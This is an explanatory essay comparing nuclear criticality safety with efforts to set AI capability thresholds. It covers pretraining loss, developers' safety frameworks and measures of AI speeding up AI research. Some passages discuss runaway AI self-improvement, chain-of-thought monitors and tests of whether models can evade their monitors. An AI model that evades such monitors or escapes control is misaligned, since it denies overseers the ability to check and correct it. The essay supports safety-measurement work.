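# Locating dangerous AI capability thresholds through small experiments: the comparison with criticality safety

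## Critical mass, capability thresholds and the argument from one to the other

Criticality safety is the branch of nuclear engineering that prevents accidental chain reactions wherever people process, store or move uranium and plutonium. Its practitioners can estimate the point at which a chain reaction would sustain itself without letting one do so. They measure assemblies of material that fall short of that point, work out how far short, and set operating limits at a margin below it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have a problem that looks similar. They want to know at what stage a new kind of model could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon, preferably without building that model. Whether small experiments could locate the danger point in AI as they locate a critical mass depends first on what a critical mass is, and the phrase is a little misleading.

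### Fission and the multiplication factor

A nucleus of uranium or plutonium can split when a neutron strikes it. The split, called fission, releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei. Others escape through the surface of the material or hit a nucleus that absorbs them without splitting.

The effective multiplication factor, k, expresses the balance as the average number of further fissions that each fission causes in a given assembly. *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy (DOE) training text, equivalently defines k as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before.

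Suppose an assembly starts with 1,000 fissions. If k is 0.9, the next generation has 900, the one after that 810, and the tenth about 350. If k is 1.1, the tenth generation has about 2,600. The count after n generations is the starting count times k to the power n. Engineers call an assembly subcritical when k is below 1 and the count shrinks, critical when k equals 1 and the count stays constant, and supercritical when k is above 1 and the count grows. A supercritical assembly produces an excursion, a burst of fission. *Nuclear Criticality Safety Guide* (Pruvost and Paxton, 1996), a Los Alamos handbook for beginners in the field, treats the radiation from an accidental excursion, which can kill people nearby, as the main danger and damage to equipment as a relatively minor concern.

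DOE's text also splits k into parts, which explains why a material has no single critical mass. In an infinitely large body of fuel, no neutrons could leak out, so k would depend only on the fuel and whatever is mixed with it. A real body has a surface, so its k is that ideal value times the fraction of neutrons that stay inside. If the ideal value were 1.5, the reaction would sustain itself once two thirds of the neutrons stayed in.

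Mass matters because neutrons in a larger body have further to travel before they reach the surface, so a smaller fraction escapes. Shape matters for the same reason, since a thin slab loses more neutrons than a sphere of equal mass. The surroundings also matter, because water, concrete, steel and the human body, which is largely water, scatter escaping neutrons back into the fuel. Two containers that are each subcritical can become critical together if someone moves them close enough, because they exchange neutrons.

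Moderation is the slowing of neutrons. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones cause fission more readily, and collisions with the hydrogen in water slow them well. A much smaller mass of fissile material can therefore go critical in solution than when dry, as the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee explains in *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020). But water also absorbs neutrons, so beyond a certain dilution, adding more lowers k again.

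*Criticality Safety in the Handling of Fissile Material*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), adds density, concentration, temperature, chemical form and the mix of isotopes to these factors. A critical mass therefore applies only to a specific configuration of material, form and shape, with a specific amount of water in and around it. A quantity that is safe in one vessel can go critical when a worker pours it into another.

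### How developers make and test a model

A modern AI model consists of a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions, and a fixed pattern of arithmetic, called its architecture, that turns an input into an output. Most language models use some version of the transformer, a 2017 design that processes each piece of text using information from the pieces around it. Models with the same architecture can differ in size, training data and training method.

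Training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts each successive word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held out of training. They calculate it by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct word. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-four chance would have a loss of about 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, and here it would be 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words.

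Later training turns a text predictor into a model that can carry out tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing a program that must pass a set of checks. A grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The pretraining loss is measured before this stage, so it does not reflect the skills that reinforcement learning adds.

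Because the full process is expensive, developers usually train small versions first and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss or task score to model size, data or computing power. They use the formula to project how well a larger model will perform. To find out what a finished model can do, they set it tasks, and the result depends partly on the testers. Better prompts, software tools or a little further training can bring out abilities that don't appear when the model is asked a plain question. Developers call this elicitation.

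### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer or regulator has named in advance as requiring stronger safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, describes this as an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary to meet that requirement. Most leading developers now publish such commitments in documents called safety frameworks.

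Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A model that could reliably get a science graduate past the practical obstacles to making a dangerous pathogen would exceed this threshold, but one that can only explain textbook genetics would not. Testers might check whether a model exceeds it by having specialists grade the model's advice, or by comparing what novices manage with and without its help.

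Physics sets the critical threshold at k = 1, while a company writes its own capability thresholds, mostly in words. The same evaluation found that only one Anthropic threshold, the higher of those for automated AI research, had a fairly precise numerical definition, and it found no indication of how the company would measure it.

### Who has compared the two

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few concern measurement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them under early development of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. These works typically discuss a treaty, an agency or an arms race.

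A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued that the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities, since AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries and is far harder to contain. Hatz cites other critics who point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and difficult to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that an analogy can still supply concepts and warnings where the two domains differ. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to borrowing a method of estimation, which works only if the relevant features are alike.

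Fewer writers compare thresholds directly. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI practice with practice in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They report that American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor core stays below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. In AI, they found that both the conditions and the responses that may follow are loosely defined. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also take nuclear risk analysis as the precedent, and note that governments have yet to agree how much risk from AI is tolerable.

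The same comparison came up in a session on thresholds that the UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Participants came from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies, the EU AI Office and civil society. The OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a passage headed "Beware the analogy". Aviation regulators can require that a catastrophic failure have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set such figures for the most advanced AI systems, which are new, keep changing and have produced few recorded incidents. These systems also have so many uses that their risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry was still new when people there began to discuss thresholds.

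The reply carries some weight against the complaint about novelty but does not address the point about general-purpose systems. Both sides were also discussing risk thresholds, which limit how probable or how severe a harm may be. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) distinguishes these from capability thresholds and suggests using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is too much, then use a model of how harm could occur to estimate the level of capability that would cause it. An engineer cannot use a figure for tolerable core damage to work out at what point a particular tank of solution goes critical. The warning at the summit therefore does not settle whether the methods of criticality safety would work for AI.

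Katalina Hernandez comes closer to the physical comparison in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Hernandez argues that nuclear treaties worked because they restricted things inspectors could check, such as quantities of fissile material and the range of missiles, and asks for equally clear limits on AI capabilities such as autonomous replication. However, negotiators chose those treaty limits, and Hernandez doesn't explain how to discover the right ones for AI.

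*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, recounts how Enrico Fermi's team brought a stack of uranium and graphite just past the critical point, to a k of 1.0006, in December 1942. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000 times, and Fermi had said beforehand that it would climb without levelling off. The experiment took place in a rackets court in the middle of a city, with few visible safety measures. The supplement argues against confidence in AI development on the grounds that Fermi's understanding of the process prevented a disaster, and nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

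Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the vocabulary of criticality to describe the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. The paper defines a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, where a is how strongly a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives the process of building the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R exceeds 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Like neighbouring containers of fissile material, several laboratories can each be subcritical but supercritical together if improvements pass between them.

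R is the closest equivalent in AI to k, but it does not measure dangerous capability. Burtsev stresses that R need not cross 1 at any particular level of capability. A model could help with a biological weapon while R was well below 1. No one can yet measure R with a test either, because current evaluations do not establish how much a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of subsequent AI development.

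### The argument in six premises

The argument from critical mass to capability thresholds is that developers can measure weak systems, estimate where danger begins, and stay below that point. The argument needs six premises to justify confidence in this approach for a new AI architecture.

1. The dangerous capability begins at a threshold on a scale that developers can measure.
2. Something measurable below the threshold shows how near it is.
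3. The estimate carries over to new designs.
4. A margin can cover the error in the estimate.
5. People will stay inside the margin.
6. If a system crosses the threshold anyway, people can detect the crossing and survive it.

In criticality safety, the corresponding scale is the neutron multiplication factor, k, and the threshold is 1. Engineers count neutrons while k is still below 1 and plot the inverse of the multiplication, then extend the plot to estimate the critical point. They may then have to carry estimates over from tested materials and shapes to untested ones. The safety margin is set by a maximum permitted value of k. Staying within it depends on plant design, procedures and the conduct of the people on shift, and alarms and distance limit the harm when those fail.

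In AI, the scale might be a score on a test of dangerous ability, and the signal might be pretraining loss or the trend across a family of small models. The new design would be an unfamiliar architecture, or a familiar one trained in a new way. The margin would be the gap between the ability a developer allows and the ability it believes to be dangerous. Maintaining that margin would depend on companies under pressure from their rivals as well as on individual engineers. Detection would mean noticing that a model had passed the threshold, preferably before its release, and survival would mean that whatever the model or its users did in the meantime caused only limited harm.

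The argument depends on some premises more than others. It needs a scale, because otherwise there is nothing to estimate. Without a signal from below the threshold, a developer can locate the threshold only by crossing it, and safety then depends on detecting the crossing and surviving it. The sixth premise would be unnecessary if the estimate, the margin and the discipline were all perfect.

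## Is there a single scale on which dangerous capability has a threshold?

The argument from critical mass to capability thresholds first requires a scale and a point on it where danger begins. Criticality safety has both. An assembly that starts with 1,000 fissions and has a k of 0.99 will have almost none left after 1,000 generations. With a k of 1.01, the thousandth generation has about 21 million. A small change in the assembly separates these outcomes, and the boundary between them, k = 1, follows from what k measures rather than from anyone's choice. Engineers choose the upper subcritical limit, which is the highest calculated k they allow, but they set it below a boundary that exists regardless of their decision.

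Capability thresholds are not based on any such boundary. Suppose that one novice in ten can complete some hazardous laboratory task unaided, and that with help from four successive models the figure rises to 12, 17, 25 and 36 percent. Anthropic's weapons threshold depends on whether a model helps "significantly". One person might say that the second model does, and another that only the fourth does. Further tests could not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much help is too much. A threshold that people have chosen can still be useful, as long as a developer can measure how far a model is from it, but no change in the model's behaviour will show that the developer set it in the wrong place.

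### Thresholds of use and thresholds of feedback

Safety frameworks cover two different dangers. A use threshold concerns what people can do with a model, such as a novice getting help with a pathogen. A feedback threshold concerns the risk that AI will speed up its own development until people can't keep up.

A use threshold is more like the dose of a poison than like a critical mass. Expected harm rises with the model's ability, the number of ill-intentioned users and the weakness of society's defences. An epidemic may multiply once it starts, but one person's success with a pathogen doesn't give the next person a better model.

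A feedback threshold does work like a chain reaction, because each generation's output feeds the next. If each gain in AI research ability produces another nine tenths as large, the gains shrink and their total approaches ten times the first. If each gain is eleven tenths of the one before, the gains keep growing until something else stops them. Burtsev's reproduction number, R, expresses this condition, and R = 1 is a boundary in the same sense as k = 1. The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

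Even here the resemblance is partial. Generations of neutrons follow each other in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a new AI model takes months and people decide whether to start it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has delayed the pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Another difference is that k stays constant as long as the assembly doesn't change, but each new AI model alters the process that produces its successor, so a ratio that held for one generation may be wrong for the next.

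### The fission argument about intelligence

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses fission to argue that steady progress can have sudden consequences. As someone adds uranium to a pile, k rises smoothly from just below 1 to just above it. The neutrons and collisions are of the same kind as before, but a reaction that would have died out now keeps growing.

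Another part of the argument is a comparison of human and chimpanzee brains. They have the same main parts, and the chief anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, but the eventual gap in ability was enormous. If intelligence has thresholds of this kind, an AI might cross one through an ordinary increase in size. It might also cross one when developers fix a single weakness, such as poor long-term memory, or when AIs become able to build better AIs.

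The case for gradual change rests mainly on measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the supplement acknowledges that this length has followed a roughly exponential curve for several years. An exponential curve has the same doubling time throughout, so no point on it stands out as a threshold like k = 1. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's measure sped up by 40 percent that October. Both accelerations are marked, but neither looks like runaway growth.

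The human case also gives limited support, since it happened only once. Language may have taken our ancestors over the threshold, but AI models have had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start. The supplement concedes that none of these therefore has to be a threshold for AI.

But smooth curves don't refute the fission argument, because k also changes smoothly, and a record of it rising steadily to 0.99 would have looked reassuring too. The argument does not, however, give any reason to think that a particular threshold is close. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement says that nobody knows where the thresholds lie or how far current models are from them, because nobody understands what made the difference in humans. So Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument borrows most directly from fission, deny that AI developers can locate thresholds through small experiments as criticality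 engineers do. Their book's larger case doesn't depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI keeps improving, at whatever speed, until it surpasses people. Thresholds matter to that case because they would leave less time to respond.

### The scales in use

Developers and regulators could set a limit on any of several scales, but those available early in a model's development tend to be the least directly related to harm.

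Computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is the earliest measure available, because developers know roughly what that number will be before a run begins. This helps anyone who wants to stop short of a limit, but developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Outsiders had assumed far more, and some of these models were among the most advanced available. A fixed ceiling on computing power would therefore allow more capable models each year.

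Pretraining loss captures those gains in efficiency, because a better method lowers the loss for the same amount of computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, making this argument for using loss rather than computing power. Developers can also measure the loss during pretraining, before anyone tests the model on a task. However, Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it succeeds at tasks, although the two have correlated surprisingly well.

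Epoch's Capabilities Index requires a finished model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as the result of the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this places models and tests on a common scale, so analysts can estimate a model's score from whichever tests it has taken. The size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the fit, much as with IQ, so a rise in ECI from 130 to 140 may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150. Neither rise shows whether the model can help with a pathogen.

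A capability threshold addresses that question directly, but applying it requires judgement about what counts as help and how hard the testers tried. A risk threshold, which limits harm itself, is closer still to what people care about. But whether a developer has met it depends on users and defences as much as on the model, so testing the model alone can't establish that.

None of these scales has a value that stands out as 1 does for k. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a loss of 0.8 or an index score of 150 means nothing for safety until someone attaches consequences to it.

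### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, or equivalently by pretraining loss, and use the measure to inform shared safety standards. He thinks most of AI's intelligence comes from training ever better text predictors, and that other techniques mainly harness it. On that view, loss is the closest one can get to a measure of intelligence.

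Pachocki also has a practical motive for the proposal. He complains that tests of specific skills soon lose their usefulness as models improve, while perplexity has remained "informative" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*). Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would also agree on common tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims.

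Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for the first time and linked several of them to abilities, but he did not name the first limit. The following table combines the levels listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the abilities that Stanciuc and Abu-Fadel report, and adds the equivalent perplexities.

| Loss | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
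| about 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5; fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4; productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.2 | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | further transformative abilities expected |

The last row does not establish a critical point, because these levels come only from OpenAI's models, measured on one small set of held-out data from the company's own codebase. A different body of text would give different numbers. Code is repetitive, which helps explain why the losses are so low. At a loss of 0.76, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

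Pachocki also matched the abilities to the losses afterwards. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 extends a pattern from a few earlier points, and no theory explains why anything should happen there. By contrast, an engineer who estimates that k is 0.95 knows from the definition of k what will happen at 1.

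Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Models with similar loss became far more capable in those years, chiefly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the abilities in the table did not depend on loss alone.

The graph's units may also differ between models. Loss is an average per token, the word or word fragment that the model predicts at each step. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so without a correction the later models would look worse at prediction than they are.

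OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. A week later, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and human abilities improved.

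Altman and Brockman's reason for a limit is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond our control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". This supports having a limit but doesn't indicate where to set it. The limit would have to be measured by the distance between AI and people, which has no agreed unit, and both AI and people change over time. In criticality safety, an engineer may revise an upper subcritical limit when better data arrive, but the critical point remains k = 1.

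### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many tests have become obsolete.

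Kaplan finds three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. Loss doesn't capture whatever reinforcement learning adds. Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or how they format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger.

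Evidence for the first drawback comes from comparing losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Capabilities Index. Both oaoage and Faisal give the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Sonnets | 130 |
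| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places but differ by 15.5 points on the index. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points. Epoch estimates that the most advanced models have recently improved by 16.6 points a year. If Anthropic's version of the index uses similar units, 22 points is about 16 months of progress with almost no change in loss.

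GPT-4.5 further weakens the case for a limit based on loss, because a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked it but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum ability but not its maximum. A developer who wants to stay below a dangerous level of capability needs to know the maximum.

Kaplan also warns that losses from different developers aren't comparable. Each company measures on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. A common limit would first require a common test, which developers would then have a reason to game. Ivanov gives a deliberately silly example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*: a model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be as capable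 as you like. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on loss would achieve by studying open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network so that anyone can run it. He sampled 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each model's loss on text and code that appeared after its training data ended, adjusted for differences in how the models divide text, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the index score from loss and release date.

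At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) would have continued if loss had stayed fixed. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once companies had nowhere else to direct their effort. A cap could well make later training improve faster than it did in this sample, and progress would then slow by less than half. Slowing AI by half might still be worth doing, as Ivanov says, but that is very different from keeping a system below a danger point.

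Kaplan's own suggestion, as Faisal describes it, replaces a single scale with three measurements. Developers would report a general capability score taken after all training, test directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and measure how much AI is accelerating AI research. Auditors based inside the companies would check the figures. This is less elegant than Pachocki's scheme, but it fits the data better.

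### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's figures also bear on how soon models might reach the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. They call this a very striking acceleration. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

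At the older rate, a developer would need roughly three years to get from a loss of 0.76 to the range between 0.70 and 0.68, compared with five or six months at the newer rate. This large difference rests on little data, since OpenAI published losses for only 13 models and few points determine the slope after the break. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Another criticism is that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code would overstate their progress. Ivanov's results count against this criticism, since the open-weight models' losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated.

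The date of the break makes it hard to treat loss as the scale of AI progress. Progress on Epoch's index nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. OpenAI's loss hardly moved over a two-year period that included this speedup, so a developer who tracked only loss would have missed it.

### How far AI now speeds up AI research

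A feedback threshold, unlike a use threshold, might have a natural boundary, so a good measure of AI's contribution to AI research would be especially valuable. Companies have begun to publish candidate measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot from inside the company of the share of research and development that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor all three. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday.

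These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI did a quarter of the work without taking up any staff time, and staff would otherwise have done all of it themselves, they would finish about 1.33 times as fast. In practice the gain could be smaller, because people supervise the work, or larger, if AI takes on projects that nobody would have had time for.

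Because of bottlenecks, a huge acceleration in one part of research can produce only a modest one overall. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how faster coding affects research as a whole, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work, but would complete only twice as many projects. This is a reason to expect feedback to build gradually unless AI relieves the other bottlenecks as well.

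Surveying researchers hasn't worked well either. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

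Outside assessors with privileged access have done better, but others can't check much of what they saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to combine it.

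*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In criticality experiments, by contrast, the neutron signal from an assembly grows stronger as the assembly approaches the critical point.

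## How engineers approach a critical point from below

The signal grows because a subcritical assembly multiplies any neutrons that enter it, and multiplies them more as k approaches 1. The argument's second premise requires a warning from below the threshold, and this growth provides it.

### Subcritical multiplication

Left to itself, a subcritical assembly contains almost no free neutrons, because every chain of fissions dies out. Experimenters therefore add a source that emits neutrons at a steady rate. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), part of a training handbook, gives the example of a source that supplies 100 neutrons per generation to a reactor with a k of 0.6. The first 100 lead to 60 in the next generation, 36 in the one after, and then about 22. But the source adds another 100 each generation, so the total goes from 100 to 160, 196 and 218,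 and eventually levels off at 250.

That final level is the sum of a geometric series. If the source supplies S neutrons per generation, the steady population is

S × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S / (1 − k)

The factor 1/(1 − k) is the subcritical multiplication factor, M. The Department of Energy calculates M as 2.5 when k is 0.6 and 71.4 when k is 0.986, so the same source would maintain almost 29 times as many neutrons in the second case. When k is 1, the series has no finite sum. Each generation fully replaces itself while the source keeps adding neutrons, so the population grows without limit.

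Halving the gap between k and 1 roughly doubles the population. In another Department of Energy example, the count rate goes from 42 to 83 per second as k rises from 0.9901 to 0.9950.

The inverse, 1/M, is more useful to plot than M because it equals 1 − k, so it falls as the assembly approaches criticality and reaches zero there. M itself climbs faster and faster, but no particular value of it marks the critical point. Operators rarely know the exact strength of their source, so in practice, as the Department of Energy explains, they divide the starting count rate by the current one. This ratio begins at 1 and reaches zero at the same point as 1/M. The graph is called an inverse multiplication plot, or 1/M plot.

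### A worked example

Control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them from a reactor raises k. In the Department of Energy's worked example, an operator withdraws the rods two inches at a time and records the count rate at each position. For each reading, the last column of the table gives the rod position at which a straight line through that reading and the previous one would reach zero.

| Rod withdrawal (inches) | Counts per second | Starting count ÷ current count | Estimated critical position (inches) |
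|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The handbook puts criticality at about 13 inches. An operator who relied on the first two readings would have expected it at 22 inches and could have withdrawn the rods well past the true point. Withdrawing the rods the first two inches had little effect on the count, probably because the end of a control rod usually sits near the edge of the core, where neutrons are scarce.

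The estimate barely changes from the third reading onwards. At 4 inches, the count had risen by only a third and the rods had covered less than a third of the distance, but the line already gave an estimate within a fraction of an inch of the final answer. The operator couldn't yet have known that 13.2 inches was right and 22 was wrong. Confidence was justified only after another reading or two gave nearly the same answer.

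The operator also has to wait after each withdrawal before reading the counter. The neutron population takes a minute or two to climb to its new level, and longer near criticality. A reading taken too early is too low and makes the critical point look further away than it is.

### Why real plots curve

A 1/M plot is straight only if each step reduces 1 − k by the same amount and the detector's count stays proportional to the whole neutron population. Real experiments seldom meet both conditions.

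TU Dresden's *Critical Experiment* (2015), a set of instructions for students at the university's training reactor, distinguishes a safe curve from a dangerous one. The safe curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. A line through its early points reaches zero too soon, so the students think they are nearer to criticality than they are. The dangerous curve stays high and then plunges, so a line through its early points reaches zero too late. A line through the first two readings in the rod example also reaches zero too late.

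The shape the students get depends mainly on where they put the source and the detector. Suppose a detector is so close to the source that it records 100 neutrons a second directly from the source, plus 10/(1 − k) a second from multiplication in the fuel. It would count 150 a second at a k of 0.8 and 200 at a k of 0.9. On a graph of inverse counts against k, a line through those two points reaches zero at a k of 1.2, far beyond the real critical point, k = 1. Readings at 0.9 and 0.95 lower the estimate to 1.05, and readings at 0.95 and 0.975 lower it to 1.01. The estimate improves even though the detector hasn't moved, because multiplied neutrons make up a growing share of the count.

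The material can also make the plot curve. Plutonium itself emits neutrons, so every piece that experimenters add is a further source. A neutron released near the centre of a stack is more likely to cause fission than one released near the edge, where it can escape. Equal pieces in different positions therefore change the count by different amounts. *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, a Los Alamos paper from 2000, describes a correction that compares the multiplication from the actual source with that from an imaginary source whose neutrons are distributed like those from fission in the assembly. According to the paper, curved plots are the usual result, and some of them overestimate the critical mass.

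The students at Dresden guard against this by using two detectors. They extrapolate from each one separately and base their next step on the estimate that puts the critical point nearer.

### Rules for critical experiments

Some experimenters have died in excursions they caused while adding material by hand, and published rules now describe safer methods. The American standard is the American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000), which the American National Standards Institute reaffirmed in 2024. It requires managers to approve written limits for each facility and arrange an independent review of every new experimental programme.

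The standard's foreword acknowledges that experimenters often can't fix the exact settings of controls or shutdown devices beforehand, because the experiment is meant to discover them. An accidental excursion is therefore more likely than anyone would tolerate in a power reactor. The standard accepts this risk because an assembly that has never run at high power lacks the large stock of radioactive fission products and stored energy that a power reactor builds up. Shielding can then protect the staff, who operate the assembly remotely. Even in criticality safety, engineers don't rely on the estimate alone, and they plan for it to fail sometimes.

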